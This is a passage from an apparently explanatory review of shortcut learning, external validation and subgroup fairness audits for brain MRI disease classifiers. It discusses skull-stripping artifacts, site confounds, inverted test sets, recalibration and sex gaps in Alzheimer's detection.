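Shortcuts can also come from the developers' own software. Before training, many teams run a skull-stripping program, which removes the skull, eyes and neck from each scan and leaves the brain on a black background. This should stop the network from using anything outside the brain, but it also creates a sharp new edge around the brain. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) points out that a network may use that edge, whose position can depend on the stripping software as well as on brain shrinkage.

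The same group at the Medical University of Graz later tested this more fully in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). They used T1-weighted 3-tesla scans from ADNI: 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people with normal cognition. They matched the two groups of scans by age and sex. They then used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept all of each person's scans in the same set.

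They prepared eight versions of every scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the skull-stripped brain. In each set of four, one was the ordinary greyscale image and three were black and white, with every voxel above a brightness threshold turned white and the rest black. The black-and-white images keep outlines but lose most of the contrast between grey and white matter. The researchers trained the same small network on each version up to 30 times, using ten random splits and three random starting points. The table gives its average accuracy on the test sets.

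| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised the accuracy of the greyscale version by more than 10 points. In the stripped scans, removing the contrast inside the brain lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so the networks needed little more than shape. Tinauer and colleagues also made heatmaps of how much each voxel contributed to the decisions, and concluded that the networks relied on the contours introduced by skull-stripping. The results varied considerably between runs, probably in part because each test set had only about 54 people. The 95% interval was 74–88% for stripped greyscale scans and 61–83% for whole-head ones.

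Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so an outline that follows the shrinkage carries real information about the disease. The network also did better with whole-head images at the high threshold than with greyscale ones, which suggests that clear boundaries help it even with the skull in place. But an edge made by software could lead a network to neglect other signs of the disease. An earlier version of the paper, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025), gives the example of changes in contrast between grey and white matter. The site could also have been a shortcut, because the scans came from several sites and scanner makers, and the researchers matched patients and healthy people only by age and sex.

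Other researchers have interpreted a similar result differently. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2025) reports that skull-stripping raised the balanced accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes the gain to the removal of irrelevant features. A higher score on held-out scans fits both explanations.

A subgroup table would not have answered the question either, because every scan in a skull-stripped test set has been through the same program. Changing the images and retraining can help. Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) found in *An unexpected confounder* that networks used brain shape to tell scans from different databases apart. Warping the images to align the brains' contours removed the effect. Tinauer and colleagues had also warped their scans to a common template, but they note that this does not fully correct for shrinkage.

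### Keeping people and sites together

Developers can fix some of these problems without collecting new data. The simplest fix is to split by person, so that all of someone's scans go into the same set, either training or test. Developers should also use only the training cases to fit any preprocessing that learns from data, including harmonisation, which adjusts images or measurements to remove site effects. Splitting by person prevents the network from scoring well by recognising individuals, but doesn't prevent it from using shortcuts that different people share. In the two-site example, where everyone has one scan, the model would still score 80%.

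In leave-one-site-out testing, developers train the model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this until each site has served as the test. A common variant divides the sites into several groups, called folds, and leaves out one fold at a time.

In a large study of depression, Belov and colleagues pooled brain measurements from 5,365 people in 30 cohorts, four of which contained only patients. When every fold included people from all the cohorts, the best balanced accuracy was about 62%. When they kept each cohort within a single fold, the classifiers did little better than chance. Harmonising the measurements also lowered balanced accuracy in the mixed folds to about 52%, which suggests that most of the apparent success had come from differences between sites.

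*Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up that tested a deep network on more detailed measurements of the brain's surface from 7,012 people. The network's balanced accuracy was 58% with sites mixed across folds and 51% on unseen sites. A simpler classifier scored 55% and 53%. A model with accuracy this low barely works for anyone, so an audit by sex or age would reveal little.

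Performance can drop at unseen sites for reasons other than a shortcut. The cohorts in the earlier depression study ranged in average age from 15 to 73, so a model tested on an unseen cohort might have been trained on very few people of that age. Good performance at unseen sites does not rule out a shortcut, because sites in the same project often follow the same recruitment rules and process their scans with the same software, and a shortcut that comes from either will work at all of them.

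Leave-one-site-out testing also has practical limits. If a site has only patients and no healthy controls, an auditor can measure sensitivity there but not the false-positive rate or AUROC. Each round also trains a new model, so the results describe the training method rather than the final model. This matters most when there are few sites. In the two-site example, each round trains on a single site, where everyone was scanned on the same scanner, so the model cannot learn the shortcut. The final model, trained on both sites, could still rely on it.

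### Removing or reversing the correlation

To test the finished model, an auditor can choose test cases that break the link between the suspected shortcut and the disease. In the two-site example, the auditor could keep 40 ill and 40 healthy people from each site, and the model would score 50%. A stricter test reverses the link. With 10 ill and 40 healthy people from site A, and 40 ill and 10 healthy from site B, the model would score 20%. A model that relied only on signs of the disease, and worked equally well at both sites, should do about as well on either set as on the original one. The drawback is a smaller sample, here 160 or 100 people instead of 400.

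The ADHD and autism researchers ran the first of these tests by selecting test cases so that about half the people from each site were patients. Accuracy was 69.9% for ADHD and 63.5% for autism, neither significantly different from before. If the ADHD model had relied mainly on the site, its accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. The model therefore apparently did not depend on the link between site and diagnosis as a shortcut, even though a classifier could identify the site from the functional scans' features with 92% accuracy.

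The most systematic comparison of balanced and reversed test sets is *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026), which tested networks on chest X-rays, retinal scans and handwritten digits, but not brain MRI. The researchers selected the training images so that 95% followed an artificial rule that a network could use as a shortcut. Nearly all the X-rays showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. For the retinal scans, the rule linked drusen (deposits under the retina) to a filter that they had applied to the images, and for the digits, it linked high numbers to thick strokes. The table gives the AUROC of a network with no correction for the shortcut.

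| Test set | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the dataset's own test set | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Balanced: no correlation | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Inverted: 95% of images break the rule | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The original test sets were not random splits of the manipulated training data, so these scores do not include the inflated figure that developers would normally see. For the X-rays, a model that relied only on the patient's sex would score 0.95 on a random split, 0.50 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted one. The network's score of 0.46 on the inverted set suggests that it used both the patient's sex and signs of fluid.

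The shortcut lowered the network's scores equally on the original and balanced X-rays, so the scores were identical and an auditor could have concluded that there was no shortcut. When Müller and Berens retrained the network with the rarer combinations repeated more often, its AUROC rose to 0.88 on both sets and 0.84 on the inverted one.

The inverted set exposed the problem because AUROC depends on pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. In the balanced set, the shortcut makes no difference in the half of pairs where both cases are the same sex, favours the right answer in a quarter of pairs, and favours the wrong answer in the remaining quarter. In the inverted set, it favours the wrong answer in 90% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95). An auditor with only a balanced set should therefore also compare sensitivity and false-positive rates between the sexes at one threshold, which would reveal a shift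 in one sex's scores.

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation in training to see when correcting for it improved results on the inverted test set. With the digits, correction made little difference until more than 85% of the images with the shortcut feature also had the matching label. With the retinal scans, improvement began at around 90%. With the X-rays, several methods already helped at between 70% and 85%. The level at which a correlation becomes a problem therefore depends on the task, so the 80% in the two-site example could matter for some tasks and not others.

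An inverted test set is a stress test, so its score does not predict how well a model will perform at any real hospital. It also tests only for the shortcut that the auditor thought of and has labels for. Müller and Berens warn that a model may have several shortcuts and can switch to another when developers remove the first. No choice of test cases can cover a scanner, age band or ethnic group that is missing from the collection.

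## Testing on cohorts from elsewhere

To test a model on a scanner or age band missing from the developers' data, an auditor needs scans from elsewhere. Most external tests use whatever data are convenient, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers. A convenient cohort may resemble the training data so closely that the test is barely harder than one on a random split of that data.

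### Choosing the cohort

Riley and colleagues advise first identifying which patients doctors will use the model on, and in what setting, then looking for data that match. A test measures what they call reproducibility if its population and setting are like those in the training data, and transportability if either is intentionally different. Transportability matters more to a hospital whose patients and scanners differ from the developers'.

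A cohort from another country can still have images similar to the training data, and one scanned on different scanners can still have similar patients. AddNeuroMed, a European study of Alzheimer's disease, designed its scanning protocols to be compatible with ADNI's, so a model trained on ADNI can do well there without processing an unfamiliar kind of scan. *AdaptAD* (2026), which presents a model for staging Alzheimer's disease, used OASIS-3 as its external cohort and acknowledges that the participants in both its cohorts were, on average, well educated and carefully assessed.

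Some cohorts were scanned on only one machine, so they cannot be used to compare a model's accuracy between scanners. *LoV3D* (2026) reports that a model classified 95.4% of scans correctly in MIRIAD, a London cohort with 523 scans from one 1.5 tesla machine. This is a good result on new data, but the cohort has only 69 people, 23 of them healthy. All 24 errors were scans of healthy people that the model labelled as mild impairment, and a few people with many scans each could account for them.

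The cohort also needs enough people in each group. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating the number for each model instead. When they simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model on 100 patients at a time, the estimated true risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30%.

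Even 100 diseased and 100 healthy people per group is a small sample for comparing groups. If AUROC is about 0.85 in two such groups, the 95% interval for the gap between them extends about 0.08 to either side. *AdaptAD* had only 66 people with mild cognitive impairment and 100 scans from one Siemens scanner model in its external cohort, and describes both as too few for precise estimates.

Testing a foundation model on external scans also requires checking that those scans were not in its pretraining data. *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026) compared file paths and found that 37 of the 235 scans for one task, detecting mild cognitive impairment, were also in the pretraining data. The pretraining did not use the diagnoses, so the model had not learned the answers, but those scans were not new to it. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) describes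 a cleaner design, which divided ADNI and NACC by person between pretraining and testing and kept ABIDE and a collection of tumour scans out of pretraining altogether.

Comparing file names can miss overlap between training and test data, since the same image can appear under two names and one person can have several scans. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) concludes that a check for duplicate images cannot replace a check for shared patients. A whole cohort can also appear under several names. *NS-Copilot* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity rather than MRI, found one cohort in a model's pretraining data under nine identifiers.

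### Three networks trained on UK Biobank

A recent comparison shows that a model's good score on the cohort it was trained on can be a poor guide to its performance on other cohorts. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to predict sex and age, using T1-weighted scans from 34,918 participants at three UK Biobank centres. The networks were SFCN, a relatively simple convolutional network; DenseNet, a more densely connected one; and Swin, a transformer, which learns relations between patches of the image.

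The researchers first tested the networks on 12,472 people from a fourth UK Biobank centre, in Newcastle. They then used three external cohorts, restricted to roughly the same ages: the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study (DLBS), healthy volunteers from a Parkinson's disease study (PPMI), and a public collection called IXI. The table gives the AUROC for sex and the mean absolute error for age.

| Test cohort | People | SFCN | DenseNet | Swin |
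|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | 12,472 | 1.00; 2.7 years | 1.00; 6.3 years | 1.00; 4.2 years |
| DLBS | 132 | 0.91; 5.0 years | 0.87; 7.3 years | 0.67; 7.3 years |
| PPMI | 108 | 0.85; 5.1 years | 0.84; 6.2 years | 0.80; 5.8 years |
| IXI | 319 | 0.87; 5.8 years | 0.82; 7.3 years | 0.72; 7.2 years |

All three networks identified sex almost perfectly in Newcastle, so their results there did not indicate that Swin would do much worse than SFCN in Dallas. The networks had not trained on scans from Newcastle, but UK Biobank uses the same scanner model and protocol at every centre.

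Guessing the cohort's average age for everyone in IXI would miss by about seven years, which makes the 5.8-year error of SFCN, the best network, less impressive. DenseNet's predictions barely correlated with true age even in Newcastle (r = 0.02). It had apparently failed to learn the task, so its age results are weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that simpler networks generalise better.

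The cause of the drop is unclear. The external cohorts differed from UK Biobank in scanners, recruitment and image processing. UK Biobank's scans had gone through that project's standard processing, while the researchers ran the others through a pipeline they set up themselves. Performance does not always drop on external cohorts. *OpenMAP-BrainAge* (2025) reports an error of 3.5 years in an Australian cohort, compared with 3.9 years on data from the same source as its training set.

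### Does "minimal bias" follow?

Juglan and colleagues also compared SFCN's performance across groups and concluded that it showed minimal bias by age or sex. In the abstract of a 2025 preprint of the study, *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, they wrote that they had detected no significant subgroup biases. But they tested for significant differences between the networks, not between the groups.

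The next table gives SFCN's AUROC for predicting sex in each age band, with the published 95% intervals. The last row gives a rough interval for the youngest band's AUROC minus the oldest's, estimated from the widths of the published intervals.

| Age band | DLBS | PPMI | IXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | 0.93 (0.82–1.00) | 0.88 (0.62–1.00) | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| 50–60 | 0.90 (0.77–1.00) | 0.86 (0.74–0.96) | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) |
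| 60–70 | 0.90 (0.75–0.99) | 0.83 (0.70–0.93) | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |
| Youngest minus oldest | −0.12 to 0.18 | −0.17 to 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.06 |

In PPMI, the data for people in their forties are compatible with both an almost perfect classifier and one not much better than guessing. The observed differences are small and do not show a gap, but in each cohort the data cannot rule out a gap of more than 0.10 in at least one direction. A gap that size would be serious, as large as some of the drops between UK Biobank and the external cohorts.

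For age prediction, the researchers reported errors for each sex without intervals. The estimates here are based on the interval for each whole cohort and assume that errors vary equally in both sexes.

| Cohort | Women's error (years) | Men's error (years) | Men minus women, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | 2.56 | 2.77 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) |
| DLBS | 4.85 | 4.62 | −0.23 (−1.5 to 1.0) |
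| PPMI | 4.98 | 5.32 | 0.34 (−1.1 to 1.8) |
| IXI | 5.54 | 6.23 | 0.69 (−0.3 to 1.6) |

The only clear gap is in Newcastle, where the network is about two and a half months less accurate for men than for women. That is probably too small to matter, so "minimal bias" is a fair description there. In IXI the gap is three times as large, but the true figure could be zero, or it could be more than a year and a half.

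The DLBS row also needs a correction or an explanation. The network's average error for the whole cohort was about 5.0 years, which is higher than its average error for either sex. This is impossible if the overall and separate figures cover the same people. The paper gives the cohort's size as 132 in one place and 108 in another, so the figures may be based on different participants.

This analysis does not cover ethnicity or disease. The external participants whose health status was known were healthy, and the models predicted facts that a hospital already has on file.

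### An early test on memory-clinic scans

Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues found in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (2019) that testing a model at a single external clinic can give a misleading answer. They studied AVRA, a network that rates shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4, as a radiologist would. The same neuroradiologist had rated all 3,117 scans, which came from research cohorts and European clinics, so differences between raters could not explain a drop in performance. The researchers also kept the number of training scans and the mix of ratings constant whenever they changed where the scans came from.

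The study measured the network's agreement with the radiologist by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two radiologists typically reach 0.6 to 0.8. When trained only on ADNI, the network scored 0.70 on held-out ADNI scans, 0.72 on AddNeuroMed, 0.67 at one outside clinic and 0.34 at another.

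Each of those two clinics used one 3 tesla scanner and one protocol. The network worked at the first clinic, but at the second, where tissue contrast was visibly different, it systematically rated shrinkage too low. Anyone who tested it only at the first would have wrongly concluded that it worked in clinics generally.

More varied training data improved agreement at the second clinic. Replacing some ADNI scans with scans from AddNeuroMed left it at 0.33, presumably because the two cohorts are similar. Replacing some with routine scans from a Swedish memory clinic raised it to 0.51, and a mixture of all available sources raised it to 0.58. The full mixture did not help at the first clinic, where agreement was 0.64 instead of 0.67.

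Mårtensson and colleagues also compared patients by diagnosis. Surprisingly, the network trained on ADNI, an Alzheimer's cohort, agreed with the radiologist less often for Alzheimer's patients from the European clinics (0.51) than for patients with Lewy body dementia (0.63) or dementia from Parkinson's disease (0.69). They suggest this was because the network underrated shrinkage most when it was severe, and the Alzheimer's patients had more severe shrinkage. If so, a problem with the images would look like a gap between diagnoses because the groups differed in how ill they were.

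The study gives persuasive evidence that varied training data help, because the researchers held so much else constant. But it tested only one network and did not compare performance by sex or age, so it does not show whether all patients benefit equally.

### From one Boston hospital to another

A later study trained its model on messy clinical data from the start. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real-world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) used the records of 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital for training, then tested the model on 6,662 patients from Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston, and from outside sites. The model takes up to 14 images per patient, including MRI, CT and PET scans, plus age, sex and ethnicity.

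For scans that resembled the training data, AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, to 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment. Leming and Im measured how far each test image's features lay from those of the training images, and scored the most unfamiliar images separately. Performance on those was substantially worse for every disease.

Setting unfamiliar scans aside is sensible if a hospital does the same in practice, but it complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose the model sets aside 5% of one group's scans and 30% of another's. Equal AUROCs on the remaining scans would not show that the second group gets a usable result less often. An auditor should report the share of scans set aside in each group as well as performance on the rest.

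The researchers also trained a simple model on the patients' details and scan settings, without the images. In the test data, people with dementia averaged 60 years old and those without averaged 42, so age alone would separate many of them. Adding images raised AUROC by 0.22 for Pick's disease and by 0.28 for Lewy body dementia, which suggests that the full model used more than these shortcuts. However, the test data included only nine patients with Pick's disease and 26 with Lewy body dementia.

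Testing at a different hospital did not check whether the diagnoses were correct. They came from billing codes, and the broader dementia label also counted prescriptions for memory drugs. Leming and Im note that no doctor had reviewed the diagnoses to the standard that clinical use would require. If billing codes miss dementia more often in some patients, they could do so at both hospitals, and the test might not reveal it. The ethnicity data were also unreliable, because the records only showed whether a patient identified as Hispanic, and 37% of the answers were blank.

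### Does a model made fair at home stay fair elsewhere?

The largest study of this question used mainly chest X-rays, along with skin and eye images, but no brain scans. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on one hospital's X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the patient attribute they tried to protect. They looked at the error most likely to delay treatment, labelling a sick person healthy or missing a specific disease.

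Yang and colleagues first measured how well each network encoded age, race and sex by freezing its features and training a probe to predict each attribute from them. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between the groups defined by that attribute. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that detected "no finding", 0.71 for race in those that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in those that detected a collapsed lung. These correlations are across networks, so they do not prove that encoding causes gaps. They point out that a network may encode an attribute without using it for the diagnosis.

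Several training methods closed the gaps between groups with little loss in AUROC when the networks were tested on data from the same source as their training data. Some methods gave extra weight to groups that were small or had poor results, and others penalised the network for using features that revealed a patient's group. For the "no finding" label, however, networks with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps.

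Yang and colleagues then applied the networks to X-rays from five other datasets. Networks with a higher AUROC on the original dataset generally had a higher AUROC on the others, but the same was not true of fairness. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap on the original dataset and the gap on the others ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations, where networks that were fairer on the original dataset tended to be less fair on the others. It was positive but below 0.5 in another three, and at least 0.5 in the remaining eight, where fairness on the original dataset was a reasonable guide to fairness on the others.

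Part of the change may come from the threshold. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. The threshold that gives the best F1 score depends on how common the disease is.

They also proposed a simple way to break down a new gap:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)

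In one example, a network wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate at its original hospital. At another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. This comparison does not explain why the rate rose more for women. An auditor can make the same comparison for brain MRI if the two test sets define groups and diagnoses in the same way.

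A developer with no outside data can choose the network that encodes the least about patients' attributes. Yang and colleagues found that this led, on average, to smaller performance gaps between patient groups in outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the developer's own data. It is not known whether this holds for brain MRI, where age and sex affect anatomy throughout the brain.

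### How to read a drop

A drop in performance can have several causes, and they affect different measures. The table shows what would usually happen if only one thing changed.

| Change at the new hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer | Same | Same | Too high |
| Patients have milder disease | Lower | Sensitivity falls | Too low |
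| Doctors count more borderline cases as diseased | Usually lower | Sensitivity usually falls | Too low |
| Staff set a higher threshold | Same | Both fall | Same |
| The scanner lowers every score equally | Same | Both fall | Too low |
| The scanner obscures signs of disease | Lower | At least one usually worsens | Hard to predict |

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of disease frequency in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks for 30 medical imaging tasks on balanced data, then tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the original data were no longer the best. AUROC and balanced accuracy remained reliable. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, which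 adjusts the scores to match actual risks.

The same reasoning applies to gaps between groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if disease frequency is the only thing that changes within each group, gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, though some other fairness measures can change. If an auditor finds a new gap in sensitivity at an unchanged threshold, and chance can't explain it, something other than disease frequency must have changed.

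A difference in case mix, meaning the range of patients and how ill they are, can change a model's performance even if the patterns the model relies on still hold. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a score for blood clots in the leg that doctors developed for hospital outpatients. The score did not safely rule out clots in patients at general practices. Brain MRI models could have a similar problem if they are developed on a research cohort, which often excludes people with several illnesses, and then used in a memory clinic.

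### Separating one cause by recalibration

Suppose a model gives accurate risks at a clinic where half of the people have a disease. For simplicity, it only gives risks of 90%, 50% or 10%. An auditor tests it on 1,000 people from each of two groups at a hospital where one in ten people has the disease.

| Model's original risk | Group A: people with the disease | Group B: people with the disease | Recalibrated risk |
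|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 of 144 (50%) | 40 of 76 (53%) | 50% |
| 50% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 174 (17%) | 10% |
| 10% | 8 of 656 (1.2%) | 30 of 750 (4%) | 1.2% |

The original risks add up to 295 expected cases in group A and 230 in group B, but each group has only 100 actual cases. The model seems worse calibrated for group A.

To correct for the disease being rarer at the hospital, the auditor converts each risk to odds, the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. The overall odds of disease were 1 to 1 at the clinic and are 1 to 9 at the hospital, so the auditor divides the model's odds by nine. For example, a risk of 90% is odds of 9. Dividing by nine gives odds of 1, which is a risk of 50%. The last column gives the results.

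The recalibrated risks add up to 100 cases in group A, which is exactly right, but only 65 in group B. Lower prevalence therefore explains all of the miscalibration in group A. Group B has a second error, which lowers the expected number of cases. The original figures partly hid it because the difference in prevalence raised that number. AUROC also indicates a problem in group B, where it is 0.78, compared with 0.88 in group A and at the clinic.

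Recalibration alone cannot show why the model still performs worse in group B. People in that group might have milder disease, less accurate diagnoses or scans from a different scanner. Recalibration also doesn't remove the gap in sensitivity. If doctors act on a risk of 50% or more, the original model detects 92% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. At the same cut-off, the recalibrated model detects 72% and 40%, so the gap grows from 22 to 32 points even though the predicted risks are more accurate overall.

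Godau and colleagues' method is more flexible than this calculation because it also corrects scores that were already too extreme or too cautious. It needs an estimate of how common the disease is at the new hospital but no labelled scans from there. Both methods assume that scans of diseased people look the same as before, and that scans of healthy people do too. Group B violates this assumption, which only labelled cases from the new hospital could reveal.

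A real example from outside brain imaging shows the simpler pattern. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* used 100 patients from a cohort where lung inflammation after radiotherapy was less common to test a model that predicts it. AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 in the original cohort, but the predicted odds were almost three times too high. A correction like the one above should fix most of that error.

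When researchers have detailed records from both places, they can estimate how much each of several causes contributed to a drop in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) did this for a model that predicted deaths from hospital records. The researchers deliberately removed older patients from the training data, and differences in age then explained 29.5% of the drop between two US regions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a related method for finding the groups with the largest drops and testing whether the patients changed or the link between their characteristics and the outcome changed. Both methods would need adapting for scans, where the model's inputs are millions of voxels instead of a list of measurements.

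### What an external cohort cannot settle

A model that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* describes a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. Its calibration was excellent in several cohorts but poor in another, where it greatly overestimated the odds of the outcome. The average error across all the cohorts was almost zero. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a single external study shows only how a model performs in one place, period and group of patients.

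Testing on more cohorts helps only if they add patients or information that the earlier ones lacked. Ten volunteer studies would still leave out patients too ill to volunteer, and cohorts that did not record ethnicity cannot reveal an ethnic gap, however many people they include. An external cohort also cannot reveal a diagnostic mistake that doctors make everywhere. To find such a mistake, an auditor needs diagnoses from a better source, such as long-term follow-up or examination of the brain after death.

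A hospital can check whether the model works equally well for different groups of its own patients by testing it on them, as Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on the X-ray study, recommended in an interview with Anne Trafton of MIT News. But a small hospital may take years to collect 100 patients with the disease in each group, and a scanner upgrade in that time could change the images.

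## Disease classifiers compared by sex and age

Two studies published in 2023 reached opposite conclusions about whether brain MRI classifiers work equally well for women and men. One found a gap of more than eight percentage points in balanced accuracy, even though the researchers had balanced their data by age and sex. The other found that careful training removed such gaps. Two studies from 2026 address the question but do not settle it. All four studies took some or all of their Alzheimer's cases from ADNI.

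### A gap despite balanced data

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They expected no difference between the sexes once the data were balanced. They grouped 573 people from ADNI by diagnosis and five-year age band, then randomly removed people until each group had as many women as men. This left 432 people, with 153 healthy people and 63 patients of each sex.

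The networks processed whole 3 tesla scans, which the researchers had skull-stripped and warped to a common template. The researchers used 306 people for training, 63 for validation and 63 for testing, and kept all of a person's scans in the same set. A test set this small has about nine women and nine men with the disease, so they repeated the selection and split ten times and trained five networks on each split. The table gives the average results of all 50 networks.

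| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Most of the gap comes from missed cases. The networks missed 29% of the men with the disease and 16% of the women. A badly placed threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC also differs between the sexes. A lower threshold for men would catch more cases, but it would also raise their false-positive rate, which is already higher than the women's.

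The evidence for the gap is weaker than the published p-value of about 0.000002 suggests. The researchers calculated that value by comparing 50 results for women with 50 for men as if each came from different people. But the five networks trained on each split shared a test set, and the ten test sets overlapped. Only about 50 women and 50 men with the disease would have appeared in any of them. A rough calculation from those numbers gives 95% intervals of −0.5 to 17.5 points for the gap in balanced accuracy and 0.01 to 0.17 for the gap in AUROC. The results still favour a real gap, but it could be very small.

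The study also can't show how the gap depends on the proportion of women in the training data. The researchers considered training separate networks for each sex, but accuracy fell sharply when they halved the amount of data. The abstract names age as a possible source of bias, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by age band. Matching the ages of women and men makes the comparison between the sexes fairer, but it doesn't show whether the networks work equally well for people aged 60 and 85.

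### Were the women more ill?

Advanced disease should be easier for a classifier to detect than early disease, so the gap could have arisen because the women were more ill. Klingenberg and colleagues checked this with three clinical scales. On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, women with the disease averaged 22.9 out of 30 and men averaged 22.8. On the Clinical Dementia Rating, where higher scores are worse, women averaged 4.6 and men 4.7. Neither scale showed a significant difference in any of the ten selections. The third scale showed one in six selections, but in those the men scored slightly worse, which should have made their disease easier to detect.

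The researchers concluded that severity did not explain the gap. This is convincing for the severity of symptoms but less so for the severity of brain shrinkage, which is what the networks can detect in a scan. Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, note that women often do better than men on cognitive tests when their hippocampi are similarly damaged. If so, when a woman and a man have the same test score, the woman may have more shrinkage, which would make her disease easier to see. Comparing hippocampal volumes between the sexes, adjusted for head size, would have tested more directly whether severity explained the gap.

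Klingenberg and colleagues suggest other explanations. Earlier research found that men can have more Alzheimer's pathology than women before they develop symptoms, so some of the healthy men's brains may have looked like patients' brains. This could explain the extra false positives among men, but most of the gap is in sensitivity. A form of the disease that largely spares the hippocampus is more common in men and may better explain the sensitivity gap. *How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which diagnostic models missed a subgroup of patients with atypical patterns on MRI. That finding is not about sex, but it makes this second explanation more plausible.

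### What the explanation maps showed

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the brain the networks relied on. This method starts with a network's score for Alzheimer's disease and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it. For example, if two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. Every voxel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score. The researchers used a version that counted only evidence for the disease.

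The average maps looked much the same for women and men. In patients of both sexes, the networks relied most on the hippocampus and nearby areas, where the disease causes early damage, and very little on the motor cortex, which it affects late. The networks were therefore not obviously using the wrong part of the brain for men.

Brain regions received larger shares of the score in women, and the shares varied 10–30% more among men than among women. Klingenberg and colleagues took the larger shares as a sign that the networks were more confident about women, and the variation as some evidence that the disease itself varies more among men. However, the variation could also result from the gap. The shares add up to the score, and if the networks miss more men, then men's scores include more low values and vary more. The maps are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

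### Pooled data and "careful training"

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) were more optimistic in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*. They used three datasets, each pooled from several studies: iSTAGING for Alzheimer's disease, PHENOM for schizophrenia and ABIDE for autism. Only 37% of the people in PHENOM and 13% of those in ABIDE were female. The models used measurements that standard software had extracted from T1-weighted scans, rather than whole images.

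The researchers first used a simple three-layer neural network with little data preprocessing. On five held-out test sets, its average AUROC was 0.92 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.57 for autism. Performance differed significantly between groups in seven of 11 comparisons by sex, age, race and clinical study. For Alzheimer's disease, AUROC was higher for women than for men, as in Klingenberg and colleagues' study. For schizophrenia, it was higher for men.

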